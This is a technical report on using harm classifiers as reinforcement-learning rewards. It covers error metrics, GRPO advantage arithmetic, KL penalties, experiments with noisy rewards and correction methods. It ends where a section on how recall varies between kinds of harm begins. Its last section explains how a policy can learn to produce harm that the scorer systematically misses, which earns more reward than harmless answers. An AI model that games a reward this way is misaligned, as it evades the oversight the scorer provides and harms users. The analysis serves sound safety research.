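# Which error metrics matter when a harm classifier is used as a training reward

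## Harm classifiers as filters and as training rewards

A harm classifier is a model that estimates whether an AI system's output is harmful. Some return only a verdict, harmful or harmless, while others return a score *s* between 0 and 1, where 1 means certainly harmful. Some are small networks trained only for moderation, and others are general-purpose language models that answer a written question about the output. The term *harm scorer* covers all of these.

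Developers use harm scorers as deployment filters or as training rewards. A *deployment filter* sits between a finished language model and its users. It blocks an output or sends it for a more careful check, without changing the model. A training reward changes the model through reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each one, and shifts towards the kinds of output that received higher numbers. If the reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the harm score, the model gets the highest rewards for outputs that the scorer rates harmless. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt.

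A harm classifier does the same computation whether it is used as a filter or as a training reward, but only the reward changes which outputs the model produces. Suppose a model gives one kind of harmful answer once in every thousand outputs, and the classifier always passes it as harmless. If the classifier is used as a filter, users keep seeing that kind of answer at the same rate. If it is used as a reward, the answer gets full reward whenever the model produces it, so it becomes more common and the classifier misses more harmful outputs. When the classifier wrongly flags a harmless answer, a filter withholds that answer from one user, but a reward makes the model less likely to give that kind of answer to anyone.

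The Qwen3Guard family of harm classifiers has been used both as a filter and as a training reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a streaming version that screens text while a language model is still writing it, without retraining that model. Another version supplied the reward for training a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The reward was 1 if the classifier labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Refusals counted as safe, so they earned the full reward. In the mode without written-out reasoning, the model's refusal rate on the test prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many of these refusals may have been appropriate, because the test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones, and refusing a harmful prompt is often right. The model's win rate on a general benchmark of chat quality fell only from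 9.5% to 8.5%. A filter could not have changed the model's own refusal rate in this way, because it blocks answers without altering the model.

### Counting the errors

As a running example, suppose a scorer flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, and it scores 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful. The four possible outcomes (harmful or harmless, flagged or not) make up a confusion table.

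| | Truly harmful (200) | Truly harmless (800) |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorer flags it** | 180 caught | 40 false alarms |
| **Scorer passes it** | 20 misses | 760 correct passes |

"Positive" means harmful, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. A *miss* is a false negative, and a *false alarm* is a false positive.

*Recall*, written *t*, is the share of harmful outputs that the scorer flags: 180 of 200, or 0.90. The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags: 40 of 800, or 0.05. Each of these stays inside one column of the table, so neither depends on how many harmful outputs happen to be in the pile (provided they are harmful outputs of the same kinds as before, a condition that training can break). *Precision* runs along the top row. It is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, here 180 of 220, or about 0.82. Because it mixes the two columns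 it depends on the *harm rate*, *h*, the share of all the outputs under consideration that are truly harmful:

precision = *th* / (*th* + *f*(1 − *h*))

If the same scorer is run on a million outputs of which one in 10,000 is harmful, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision is 90 out of 50,085, or about 0.2%, although the scorer has not changed. The table below repeats the calculation for several harm rates and adds the share of passed outputs that are harmful, which filter operators care about as much as precision.

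| Harm rate | Precision | Harmful share of passed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.55% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

A training run that succeeds travels down this table, since the policy's harm rate falls and precision falls with it.

Published comparisons of guard models often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which also varies with the harm rate. The scorer in the running example has an F1 of 0.86 when 20% of items are harmful and 0.004 when one in 10,000 is. An F1 score therefore depends on the test set as well as the scorer, and most test sets contain far more harm than ordinary traffic does.

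A scorer with graded output has a recall and a false-alarm rate only once someone sets a *threshold*, the score at which an output counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and the best setting depends on how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes scorers with a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, which a user can count as either. On Aegis, a benchmark of user prompts, the largest model reaches an F1 of 91.4 when "controversial" counts as harmful and 76.0 when it counts as harmless. On ToxicChat, another prompt benchmark, the same model reaches 68.9 when the label counts as harmful and 82.8 when it counts as harmless. The better threshold differs because the people who labelled the two benchmarks applied different standards of harm.

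A scorer is *calibrated* if its scores match how often outputs are harmful, so that 30% of the outputs it scores 0.3 are truly harmful. A scorer can rank outputs perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If every harmful output scores 0.04 and every harmless one 0.02, a threshold of 0.03 separates them without error, but the scores are wrong as probabilities. This doesn't matter to an operator who only blocks or passes outputs, because a suitable threshold makes up for the poor calibration. But a reward of 1 − *s* uses the score itself, so calibration errors change the reward.

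### What operators of filters report

Filters on consumer products face conditions close to those in the bottom row of the second table. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. These figures describe what users write, not the model outputs that a harm scorer checks, but the same arithmetic applies. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that useful recall requires accepting some false positives, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that rate, the classifier in the running example raises about 555 false alarms for each harmful output it catches. To reach a precision of one half with recall still at 0.90,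 its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to roughly one in 11,000.

Operators therefore watch false alarms most closely. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are harm scorers that screen conversations with its Claude models for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the first generation, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai traffic. For the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which the scorer runs on live traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A flag rate counts true catches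 as well as false alarms, but the difference hardly matters here because almost all the traffic is harmless.

The classifier in the running example, with its 5% false positive rate, would refuse a hundred times as many harmless queries as the 2026 system, so no operator could use it as the final filter on what users receive.

A high false-alarm rate can be acceptable, however, if a flag triggers something less disruptive than a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues used two stages of scorers, in which a lightweight first stage checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a stronger second stage. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but the user never notices, so they set its threshold to flag the vast majority of the harmful examples in their internal test sets. For the second stage, they chose the threshold at which the scorer, used alone, flags 0.1% of WildChat,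 a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and accepted the resulting recall.

Recall is much harder to measure from traffic, because it requires finding the harmful outputs among the conversations that the filter passed. In the running example, when one output in 10,000 is harmful, that means looking for 10 misses among some 950,000 outputs. Operators therefore use collections of hard cases instead. Anthropic reports the rate at which human testers found serious failures, 0.005 per thousand queries. OpenAI tests its models on conversations selected as likely to draw poor responses, and warns that the error rates there do not represent average production traffic. Both kinds of figure are useful for comparing versions of a system, but neither is the recall in the confusion table, because the test cases are not a sample of the traffic that the filter handles.

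Reported precision for monitors of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) is higher than 0.2%, but still not good. According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream monitors concerned safe behaviour, so precision was between about 42% and 61%. The classifier in the running example would have a precision of 50% at a harm rate of about 5%. Such figures probably depend as much on the share of unsafe behaviour in the test data as on the monitors.

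### How a score becomes an update

In 2021, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to use one classifier first as a filter and then as a training reward. Redwood wanted a language model to continue pieces of fan fiction without ever describing an injury. In the first step, the classifier, trained on contractors' labels, would estimate the chance that a human reader would find an injury in a continuation, and the system would keep generating continuations until one scored below a threshold. In its demonstration, Redwood set the threshold at a 10% chance of injury, but noted that the classifier was badly uncalibrated and that the real chance at that score was much lower. Fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, so the team chose prompts that were.

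Generating repeatedly for each answer takes a lot of compute, so the second step was to train one model to write directly what the filter would have let through, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward function. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), the paper that followed, concerns the filter. It measures catastrophic failure by the false negative rate, or rate of misses, on the generator's filtered outputs.

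The second step, in its current form, is a loop. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set it out in four moves: sample several outputs to the same prompt from the current policy, score each one, compare each score with the rest of the group, and update the policy. The update is a policy gradient, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils down to a product of two quantities:

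Δθ ∝ *A* · ∇θ log π(*y* | *x*)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the output, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives to *y*. The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make *y* more likely. The *advantage* *A* is a single number for how good *y* was. The update makes *y* more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative. The scorer's judgment of whether *y* was harmful affects the update only through *A*.

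The simplest advantage is the reward itself, but then the updates are very noisy. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, reduces the noise without changing the expected direction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. For a group of *G* outputs with rewards *r*₁ to *r*G, the advantage of output *i* is

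*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*G)

where std is the standard deviation. In *DeepSeekMath* the groups held 64 outputs. In a recent study of harm scorers as rewards, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, used 8 outputs for each of 32 prompts at every step, over 300 steps, with 1 minus the scorer's probability of harm as the reward on harmful prompts.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to one prompt, six harmless and two harmful. The scorer flags one harmful answer and misses the other, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the flagged answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven, including the missed harmful answer, get +0.38 each. Training therefore reinforces the missed answer with the same weight as the harmless ones. If all eight rewards are equal, every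 advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. So if all eight answers had been harmless and the scorer had flagged one by mistake, the −2.65 would have gone to a harmless answer, and the group's entire signal would have come from that error.

As Lambert explains, GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output the same advantage. When the classifier misses a harmful answer, training therefore reinforces the polite opening as much as the dangerous paragraph in the middle. This is one way a surface feature that merely tends to accompany a pass can spread through a policy's outputs.

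### The KL penalty

A policy that chases a flawed reward can drift a long way from the sensible model it started as. The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the starting distribution π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over outputs that the policy now writes, of log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. Training then maximises

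expected reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

where the coefficient β sets the price of moving. GRPO in its standard form puts this term into the training loss and leaves the reward alone. It also clips how far a single batch can move the policy, which limits the speed of drift, whereas the KL penalty limits the distance.

For a fixed reward, the optimal policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*y*) / β). Suppose the starting model's outputs on a prompt match the first confusion table, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, and the scorer always returns the same verdict on the same text. Every passed output then becomes exp(1/β) times more likely relative to every flagged one. If β is small, the flagged outputs almost disappear and the passed ones keep their original proportions of 20 misses to 760 harmless outputs, or 2.6% harmful. A filter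 that rejected flagged outputs and resampled would produce the same mixture. In this idealised limit, Redwood's second step works as intended, and the reward is no more dangerous than the filter.

Only the KL term preserves the proportions. If β is zero, the objective scores all outputs that pass equally. A policy that wrote only the 20 missed kinds of harmful answer would earn an expected reward of 1, and so would a policy that wrote nothing harmful. Which of these two policies training moves towards depends on what the policy happens to sample early on and on how making one output more likely affects similar outputs. Even with some KL penalty, a real run takes a limited number of steps on shared parameters and may not reach the ideal mixture.

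In practice the KL penalty is often weak. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, and the main runs of Lee and colleagues used 0.001. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as the field moved to training on problems with checkable answers, and that many reasoning projects switch them off. That may be reasonable for mathematics with an answer key, but it seems riskier for a harm scorer with known blind spots.

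### "Positive" in research on answer-checking rewards

Much of the theory of faulty rewards comes from work on problems with checkable answers, where a program or a model compares the policy's answer with a reference and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct. In that literature, "positive" means an acceptable answer. Rad and colleagues define a false positive as an incorrect solution that receives positive reward, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses the same convention. In harm scoring, "positive" means harmful, so their false positive is a miss and their false negative is a false alarm. A reader who applies that literature's warnings about false positives to a harm classifier without translating the terms will guard against the wrong error.

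| What happens | Name in harm scoring | Name in answer checking | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad output earns the reward | miss, false negative | false positive | 10% of bad outputs |
| A good output loses the reward | false alarm, false positive | false negative | 5% of good outputs |
| A bad output loses the reward | catch (its rate is recall) | true negative | 90% of bad outputs |
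| A good output earns the reward | correct pass | true positive (its rate is recall) | 95% of good outputs |

Precision also has a different meaning in answer checking, where it is the share of accepted answers that are correct. At a harm rate of 20%, the running example has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.95 under the answer-checking definitions, compared with 0.82 and 0.90 under the harm-scoring definitions.

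Safety research also varies in what it calls "positive". *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* uses "false positive" in the usual sense of a false alarm, but treats safe behaviour as the positive class when it trains its own model to find false alarms. The Qwen team labels the safe half of its paired training prompts "positive". This report always uses "positive" to mean harmful, and converts error rates from answer-checking studies to match.

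Gupta and Joshi observe that almost every error rate in the studies they surveyed was measured on a fixed set of outputs, whereas a checker used in training scores a policy's outputs as they keep changing. They cite a checker, working without a reference answer, whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model generating the answers got stronger. For a harm classifier, this is equivalent to recall falling by three quarters with no change to the classifier itself. The measurement came from outside reinforcement learning, and a stronger generator is not the same as a policy trained against the checker. But Lee and colleagues similarly argue that evaluating a harm scorer on a fixed set of outputs cannot detect a failure that appears only under optimization.

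## How error rates scale the training signal

Random errors are the easiest to analyse, because they depend only on whether an output is truly harmful. If the scorer in the running example makes only random errors, it flags any harmful output with probability 0.90 and any harmless one with probability 0.05, whatever the wording, and it draws afresh each time. A harmful answer may slip through once, but the scorer will probably catch it the next time the policy writes it, so the policy has no blind spot to learn. (The KL calculation above assumed the opposite, a scorer that always returns the same verdict on the same text.)

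With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, a harmless output earns 1 − *f* on average and a harmful one earns 1 − *t*. The gap between them is

(1 − *f*) − (1 − *t*) = *t* − *f* = *J*

This is Youden's *J*, recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect scorer, 0 for one that flags at random, and negative for one that flags harmless outputs more often than harmful ones. In the running example, harmless outputs get an average reward of 0.95 and harmful ones 0.10, so *J* is 0.85.

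The reward gap does not depend on precision. This scorer's precision fell from 95% to 0.2% as harm became rarer, but its *J* is 0.85 at every harm rate. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, which matters to someone operating a filter. The reward gap is the difference between the average rewards of harmful and harmless outputs.

Subtracting the group average also removes part of the effect of false alarms. The average reward over all outputs is (1 − *f*) − *Jh*. After subtraction, a harmless output has an expected advantage of *Jh* and a harmful one has −*J*(1 − *h*). At a harm rate of 20%, these are +0.17 and −0.68. The subtraction cancels the term 1 − *f*, which is part of every output's expected reward, so false alarms affect the expected advantages only through *J*. If a scorer's recall and false-alarm rate both rise by five points, every output's expected reward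 falls but the expected advantages stay the same.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for the gradient in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With random errors, the expected gradient of the reward term points in the same direction as with a perfect scorer and is *J* times as long.

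### What GRPO's division by the standard deviation does

Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, and this brings the harm rate back in. When rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation σ depends only on the share of outputs that the scorer flags, *q*:

*q* = *th* + *f*(1 − *h*) = *f* + *Jh*, and σ² = *q*(1 − *q*)

Rad and colleagues show that the gap in expected advantage between good and bad outputs then becomes *J*/σ. In the running example, with a harm rate of 20%, *q* is 0.22, σ is 0.41 and the gap is about 2.05.

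They go on to derive how the share of bad outputs changes during training. Their model treats a prompt as a choice between kinds of answer and follows the average effect of many small updates. In its simplest form, with one harmless and one harmful kind of answer, it reads

d*h*/d*t*ime = −η · (*J*/σ) · [*h*(1 − *h*)]²

where η is the learning rate. The factor *h*(1 − *h*) appears twice for different reasons. Training can compare the two kinds of answer only when the policy writes both, and a given change in the policy's parameters moves a probability least when it is already close to 0 or 1.

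Every factor on the right apart from *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether the harm rate rises or falls. The rate falls towards zero if *J* is above 0 and rises towards one if *J* is below 0. If *J* is 0, it drifts randomly because of sampling noise. The model also implies that training cannot help on a prompt where the policy never writes a harmless answer, since there is no harmless answer to reinforce.

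Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on code generation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They used unit tests as the true verdict and flipped verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

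| *J* | Wrong programs passed (misses) | Correct programs rejected (false alarms) | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at *J* = 0 is clear, but the collapse at *J* = −0.1 is sharper than one would expect from such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues think over-long answers may have contributed. A deteriorating model may write more answers that exceed the length limit, and these received no reward even if they were on course to be correct, which would lower the effective *J* further.

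The two rows at *J* = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the scorer with only misses did worse. *J*/σ explains the difference better than the late-training result that Rad and colleagues link it to. About 87% of the programs were wrong at the start, so the scorer with only false alarms rejected 96% of programs, which gives a small σ and a *J*/σ of about 1.6. The scorer with only misses rejected 26%, and its *J*/σ was about 0.7. In the late-training result, errors shrink in proportion to 1/time² if the scorer never rejects a good answer and 1/time if it sometimes does. That favours the scorer with only misses, which never rejects a good answer but did worse here.

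### Equal *J* at different harm rates

The same formula gives the opposite ranking when bad outputs are rare, as they usually are for a model that already has some safety training. The table compares three scorers, all with a *J* of 0.85.

| Harm rate | *J*/σ, mostly misses (*t* = 0.86, *f* = 0.01) | *J*/σ, running example (*t* = 0.90, *f* = 0.05) | *J*/σ, mostly false alarms (*t* = 0.99, *f* = 0.14) |
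|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

At equal *J*, misses weaken the training signal more when harm is common, and false alarms weaken it more when harm is rare. GRPO divides the difference in reward between harmless and harmful outputs by the standard deviation of the rewards, which both kinds of error can inflate. False alarms do so when nearly all outputs are harmless, because they then make up most of the flags, and misses do so when nearly all outputs are harmful, because they then make up most of the passes.

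This follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have tested it on harm scorers. The code-generation result supports only the half about common errors. The formula also assumes that errors are random. If the classifier repeatedly misses harm in a recognisable kind of answer, the damage can be far greater than *J*/σ would lead you to expect.

The differences add up over a whole run. If the harm rate starts at 20% and follows the equation above, the scorer with mostly false alarms needs about twice as many steps to reduce it to 1% as the scorer with mostly misses. The scorer in the running example needs 1.9 times as many steps as a perfect scorer to reach 1%, and about 4.5 times as many to reach 0.1%. Rad and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the compute needed. That works when good and bad outputs are about equally common, but it underestimates the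 compute when harm is rare.

The formula uses the spread over all the outputs the policy might write, but GRPO measures it within one group of perhaps eight. At a harm rate of 1%, about 92% of such groups contain no harmful answer, and in a third of these the scorer in the running example flags at least one harmless answer. In those flagged groups, the entire training signal comes from scoring errors. If the errors are random, they cancel out over many groups, but they make each update noisier.

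### Whether noise only slows training

Rad and colleagues sum up their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as *J* is above 0, errors change how fast a policy improves but not where it ends up. Their own runs stopped after two passes through the data, so, as they acknowledge, they cannot settle this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the claim more directly (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or training on checkable answers). It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with both kinds of error and increased the number of answers sampled per prompt. The gap in accuracy between noisy and clean rewards persisted with substantially more compute. Sampling more answers is not the same as training for longer, though, so the theory could still hold for very long runs.

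Other experiments found small losses in accuracy. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for a share of the questions. They used PPO, an older policy-gradient method that estimates its baseline with a second network. With 40% of the questions reversed, which makes *J* 0.2 on average, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, where *J* is 0, the model did not learn.

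In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed the test results for whole groups of answers at a time. Late in training, the average score was within one point of the clean runs at flip rates up to 20%, and two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best scores were about 8 points lower at 40% and 30 points lower at 50%. Even at 50%, the model improved on its starting point, probably because a separate penalty for leaving out the code block was never reversed.

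Flipping every reward in a group is a mild kind of noise. A flip reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, and without a flip every advantage is correct. With flip probability *p*, the average advantage is therefore 1 − 2*p* times the correct one, and most groups keep the right ranking of answers. Errors on individual answers scramble the ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual answers, the best scores averaged 0.864, and when they flipped 10% of individual test results, the average was 0.854. The average was 0.900 with clean rewards and about 0.89 with whole-group flips. They ran only two seeds of each individual-flip setting.

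A harm scorer judges outputs one at a time, so its errors may look more like the individual flips, but they may still be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics checkers in which failures within groups of eight answers had a correlation of 0.53, perhaps partly because the answers shared a difficult question. Training tolerated 20% or 30% noise in the whole-group experiment, but it is not safe to assume that it would tolerate as much from a harm scorer.

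Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but the design cannot show whether misses or false alarms harm training more. For each group, one random draw determined whether all passes became failures, and a second determined whether all failures became passes. If only one of these happened, every answer received the same reward and the group provided no signal. If both happened, the advantages changed sign. Swapping the two rates does not change the probabilities of these outcomes, so any difference between the mirrored settings is due to chance (or to the size of a tiny constant in the normalisation). The pair of runs at *J* = 0.3 is better evidence of which error does more harm.

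El Mansouri and colleagues report the largest losses. They flipped the rewards of individual answers to grade-school math problems and trained two small models with Dr. GRPO for ten passes through the data. The table shows final accuracy with the raw rewards and with a correction (explained below) for the known error rates.

| *J* | Misses / false alarms | Qwen3-0.6B, raw | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, raw | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
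|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% / 0% | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.8 | 5% / 15% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.7 | 10% / 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 20% / 30% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 30% / 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.1 | 40% / 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

Accuracy falls steadily with *J* for both models, but how much it falls varies widely between models. In further runs on harder problems at *J* = 0.3, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 24.9%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell by only 0.2 points.

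### KL penalties, fixed budgets and the choice of model

A KL penalty offers one explanation for a lower endpoint, because a weaker reward signal settles at a worse balance against it, however long training runs. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for GRPO. Ignoring a small stabilising constant, and with harm in place of wrong answers, their result is

final odds of harm = starting odds × exp(−*J* / (βσ))

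where the odds are *h*/(1 − *h*) and σ takes its value at the final harm rate. With a starting harm rate of 20% and β = 1, the running example settles at about 0.6% and a perfect scorer at practically zero. Rad and colleagues also find an intermediate endpoint with a KL penalty, and at *J* = 0 it is simply the starting harm rate.

But a β of 1 is far larger than usual. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with β = 0.01. Dr. GRPO has no σ, so the exponent is −*J*/β, and under the formula, even a *J* of 0.1 reduces the odds of a wrong answer by a factor of about 22,000. On this calculation, the KL penalty can hardly explain a loss of 30 points.

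A fixed training budget seems a more likely cause. If errors slow training by a factor of two or more and the run is not extended, the policy stops at a worse point. The set-up also contributed, because El Mansouri and colleagues had switched off clipping. In a short follow-up on Llama-3.2-1B, restoring standard clipping raised accuracy with uncorrected rewards by about 6 to 7 points. For a developer with a deadline, slower training is a loss even if another ten passes would have closed the gap.

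Slower learning does not explain every result. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. That gives a *J* of 0.4, which should only slow improvement according to the theory. Qwen2.5-7B had learned at a *J* of 0.2.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, where *J* is 0, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, the explanation is still disputed. Clipping may amplify habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the optimistic results about noisy rewards may partly reflect one family of models.

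### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, a simple formula makes the reward correct on average. Write *m* for the miss rate, 1 − *t*, and replace each reward *r* by

*r̂* = (*r* − *m*) / *J*

In the running example, a pass then earns 1.06 and a flag earns −0.12. A harmful output passes 10% of the time, so its reward averages 0. A harmless output passes 95% of the time, so its reward averages 1. In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this a backward correction. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula.

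Once Dr. GRPO has subtracted the group mean, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*. It does not identify which verdicts are wrong. The scaling restores the average size of the update but enlarges its random variation by the same factor, so the method becomes erratic as *J* approaches 0. It has the same effect as giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty and taking a larger step. El Mansouri and colleagues train with AdamW, which largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, so the change of weight probably matters more. That may be why Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected noisy rewards (71.0%) than with clean ones (65.7%). El Mansouri and colleagues suggest a regularising effect, but the clean run may have had less suitable settings.

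The correction has no effect under standard GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, undoing any shift and rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the clean rewards instead. In one test with artificial noise, this raised accuracy from 75.7% to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% reached with clean rewards.

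The paper also tests the version of the correction that should have no effect. With one real reward model, this version scored 72.8%, against 76.5% for uncorrected GRPO. The paper presents the drop as confirmation that both parts of the correction are necessary. But by the paper's own algebra the two updates are identical, so the 3.7-point difference looks like variation between runs. Several of the gains reported for the correction are smaller than 3.7 points.

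In the same experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues tested *J* on two real reward models, estimating their error rates on correct answers and deliberately corrupted ones. AceMath-7B-RM had 2% misses and 39% false alarms, for a *J* of 0.59. A Llama-based reward model had 22% misses and 32% false alarms, for a *J* of 0.46. With its higher *J*, AceMath-7B-RM should have trained the better policy under Dr. GRPO, but without correction it trained the worse one in both comparisons (52.5% against 64.0% for Llama-3.2-1B, and 70.9% against 72.6% for Qwen3-0.6B). Correction raised all four results by 2.3 to 6.7 points but did not change the order. Estimation error may be part of the reason, since their bound allows *J* to be off by about 0.11 with 747 answers of each kind. It seems at least as likely that the reward models scored the policies' own answers differently from the corrupted ones.

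Cai and colleagues offer a second method, a forward correction, which needs only the false-alarm rate. A developer can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second checker. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the method scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Leaving the errors uncorrected also hurt performance outside the training task, lowering Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

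Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every output in a class. Zhu and Kang broke this assumption by using a model's own wrong answers as the reference answers, so that the reward favoured mistakes the model was already inclined to make. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction then failed even with the true error rates. They found no test of either method against a miss that the policy can learn to trigger. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that rewarding systematic errors like these can make the reward rise while correctness falls, and that developers cannot in general detect such errors from what they observe during training.

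## Recall: harmful outputs the scorer misses

Average recall weights every harmful output equally, but training can change the mix of harms a policy produces. If the scorer misses one recognisable kind of harm, the policy can produce more of that kind and less of the kinds the scorer catches.

Suppose the scorer in the running example (recall 0.90, false-alarm rate 0.05) never catches one kind of harm that makes up 5% of harmful outputs. Among 1,000 outputs with a harm rate of 20%, that is 10 outputs. If the scorer flags 180 of the other 190 harmful outputs, its overall recall is still 0.90 and the confusion table is unchanged.

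| Kind of output | Number | Recall | Average reward | *J* for this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 800 | – | 0.95 | – |
| Harm the scorer usually catches | 190 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Harm the scorer never catches | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

The missed kind of harmful output has a *J* of −0.05, so its average reward is higher than that of a harmless answer. Training may therefore not remove it, even though the overall *J* is 0.85.

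Missed harmful outputs have this advantage because the scorer never flags them, while it sometimes flags harmless answers. If the policy can learn which harmless answers the scorer never flags, those also earn 1.00 and the advantage disappears. Even then, the reward doesn't favour those answers over the missed harmful outputs.

A weak KL penalty magnifies even a 0.05 edge in reward. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the missed kind of harm relative to harmless answers by exp(0.05/β). *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04, which gives a factor of 3.5, so the missed kind rises from 1% of outputs to about 4% while the other kind of harm almost disappears. The main runs of Lee and colleagues use a β of 0.001, which gives a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so almost all of the optimal policy's outputs are the missed kind. A real run may stop long before reaching either optimum.

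A miss like this is a *systematic error*, meaning it depends on a property of the output that the policy can learn to produce. It is also a *reachable miss* if the policy writes such outputs often enough for training to reinforce them.

### How recall varies between kinds of harm

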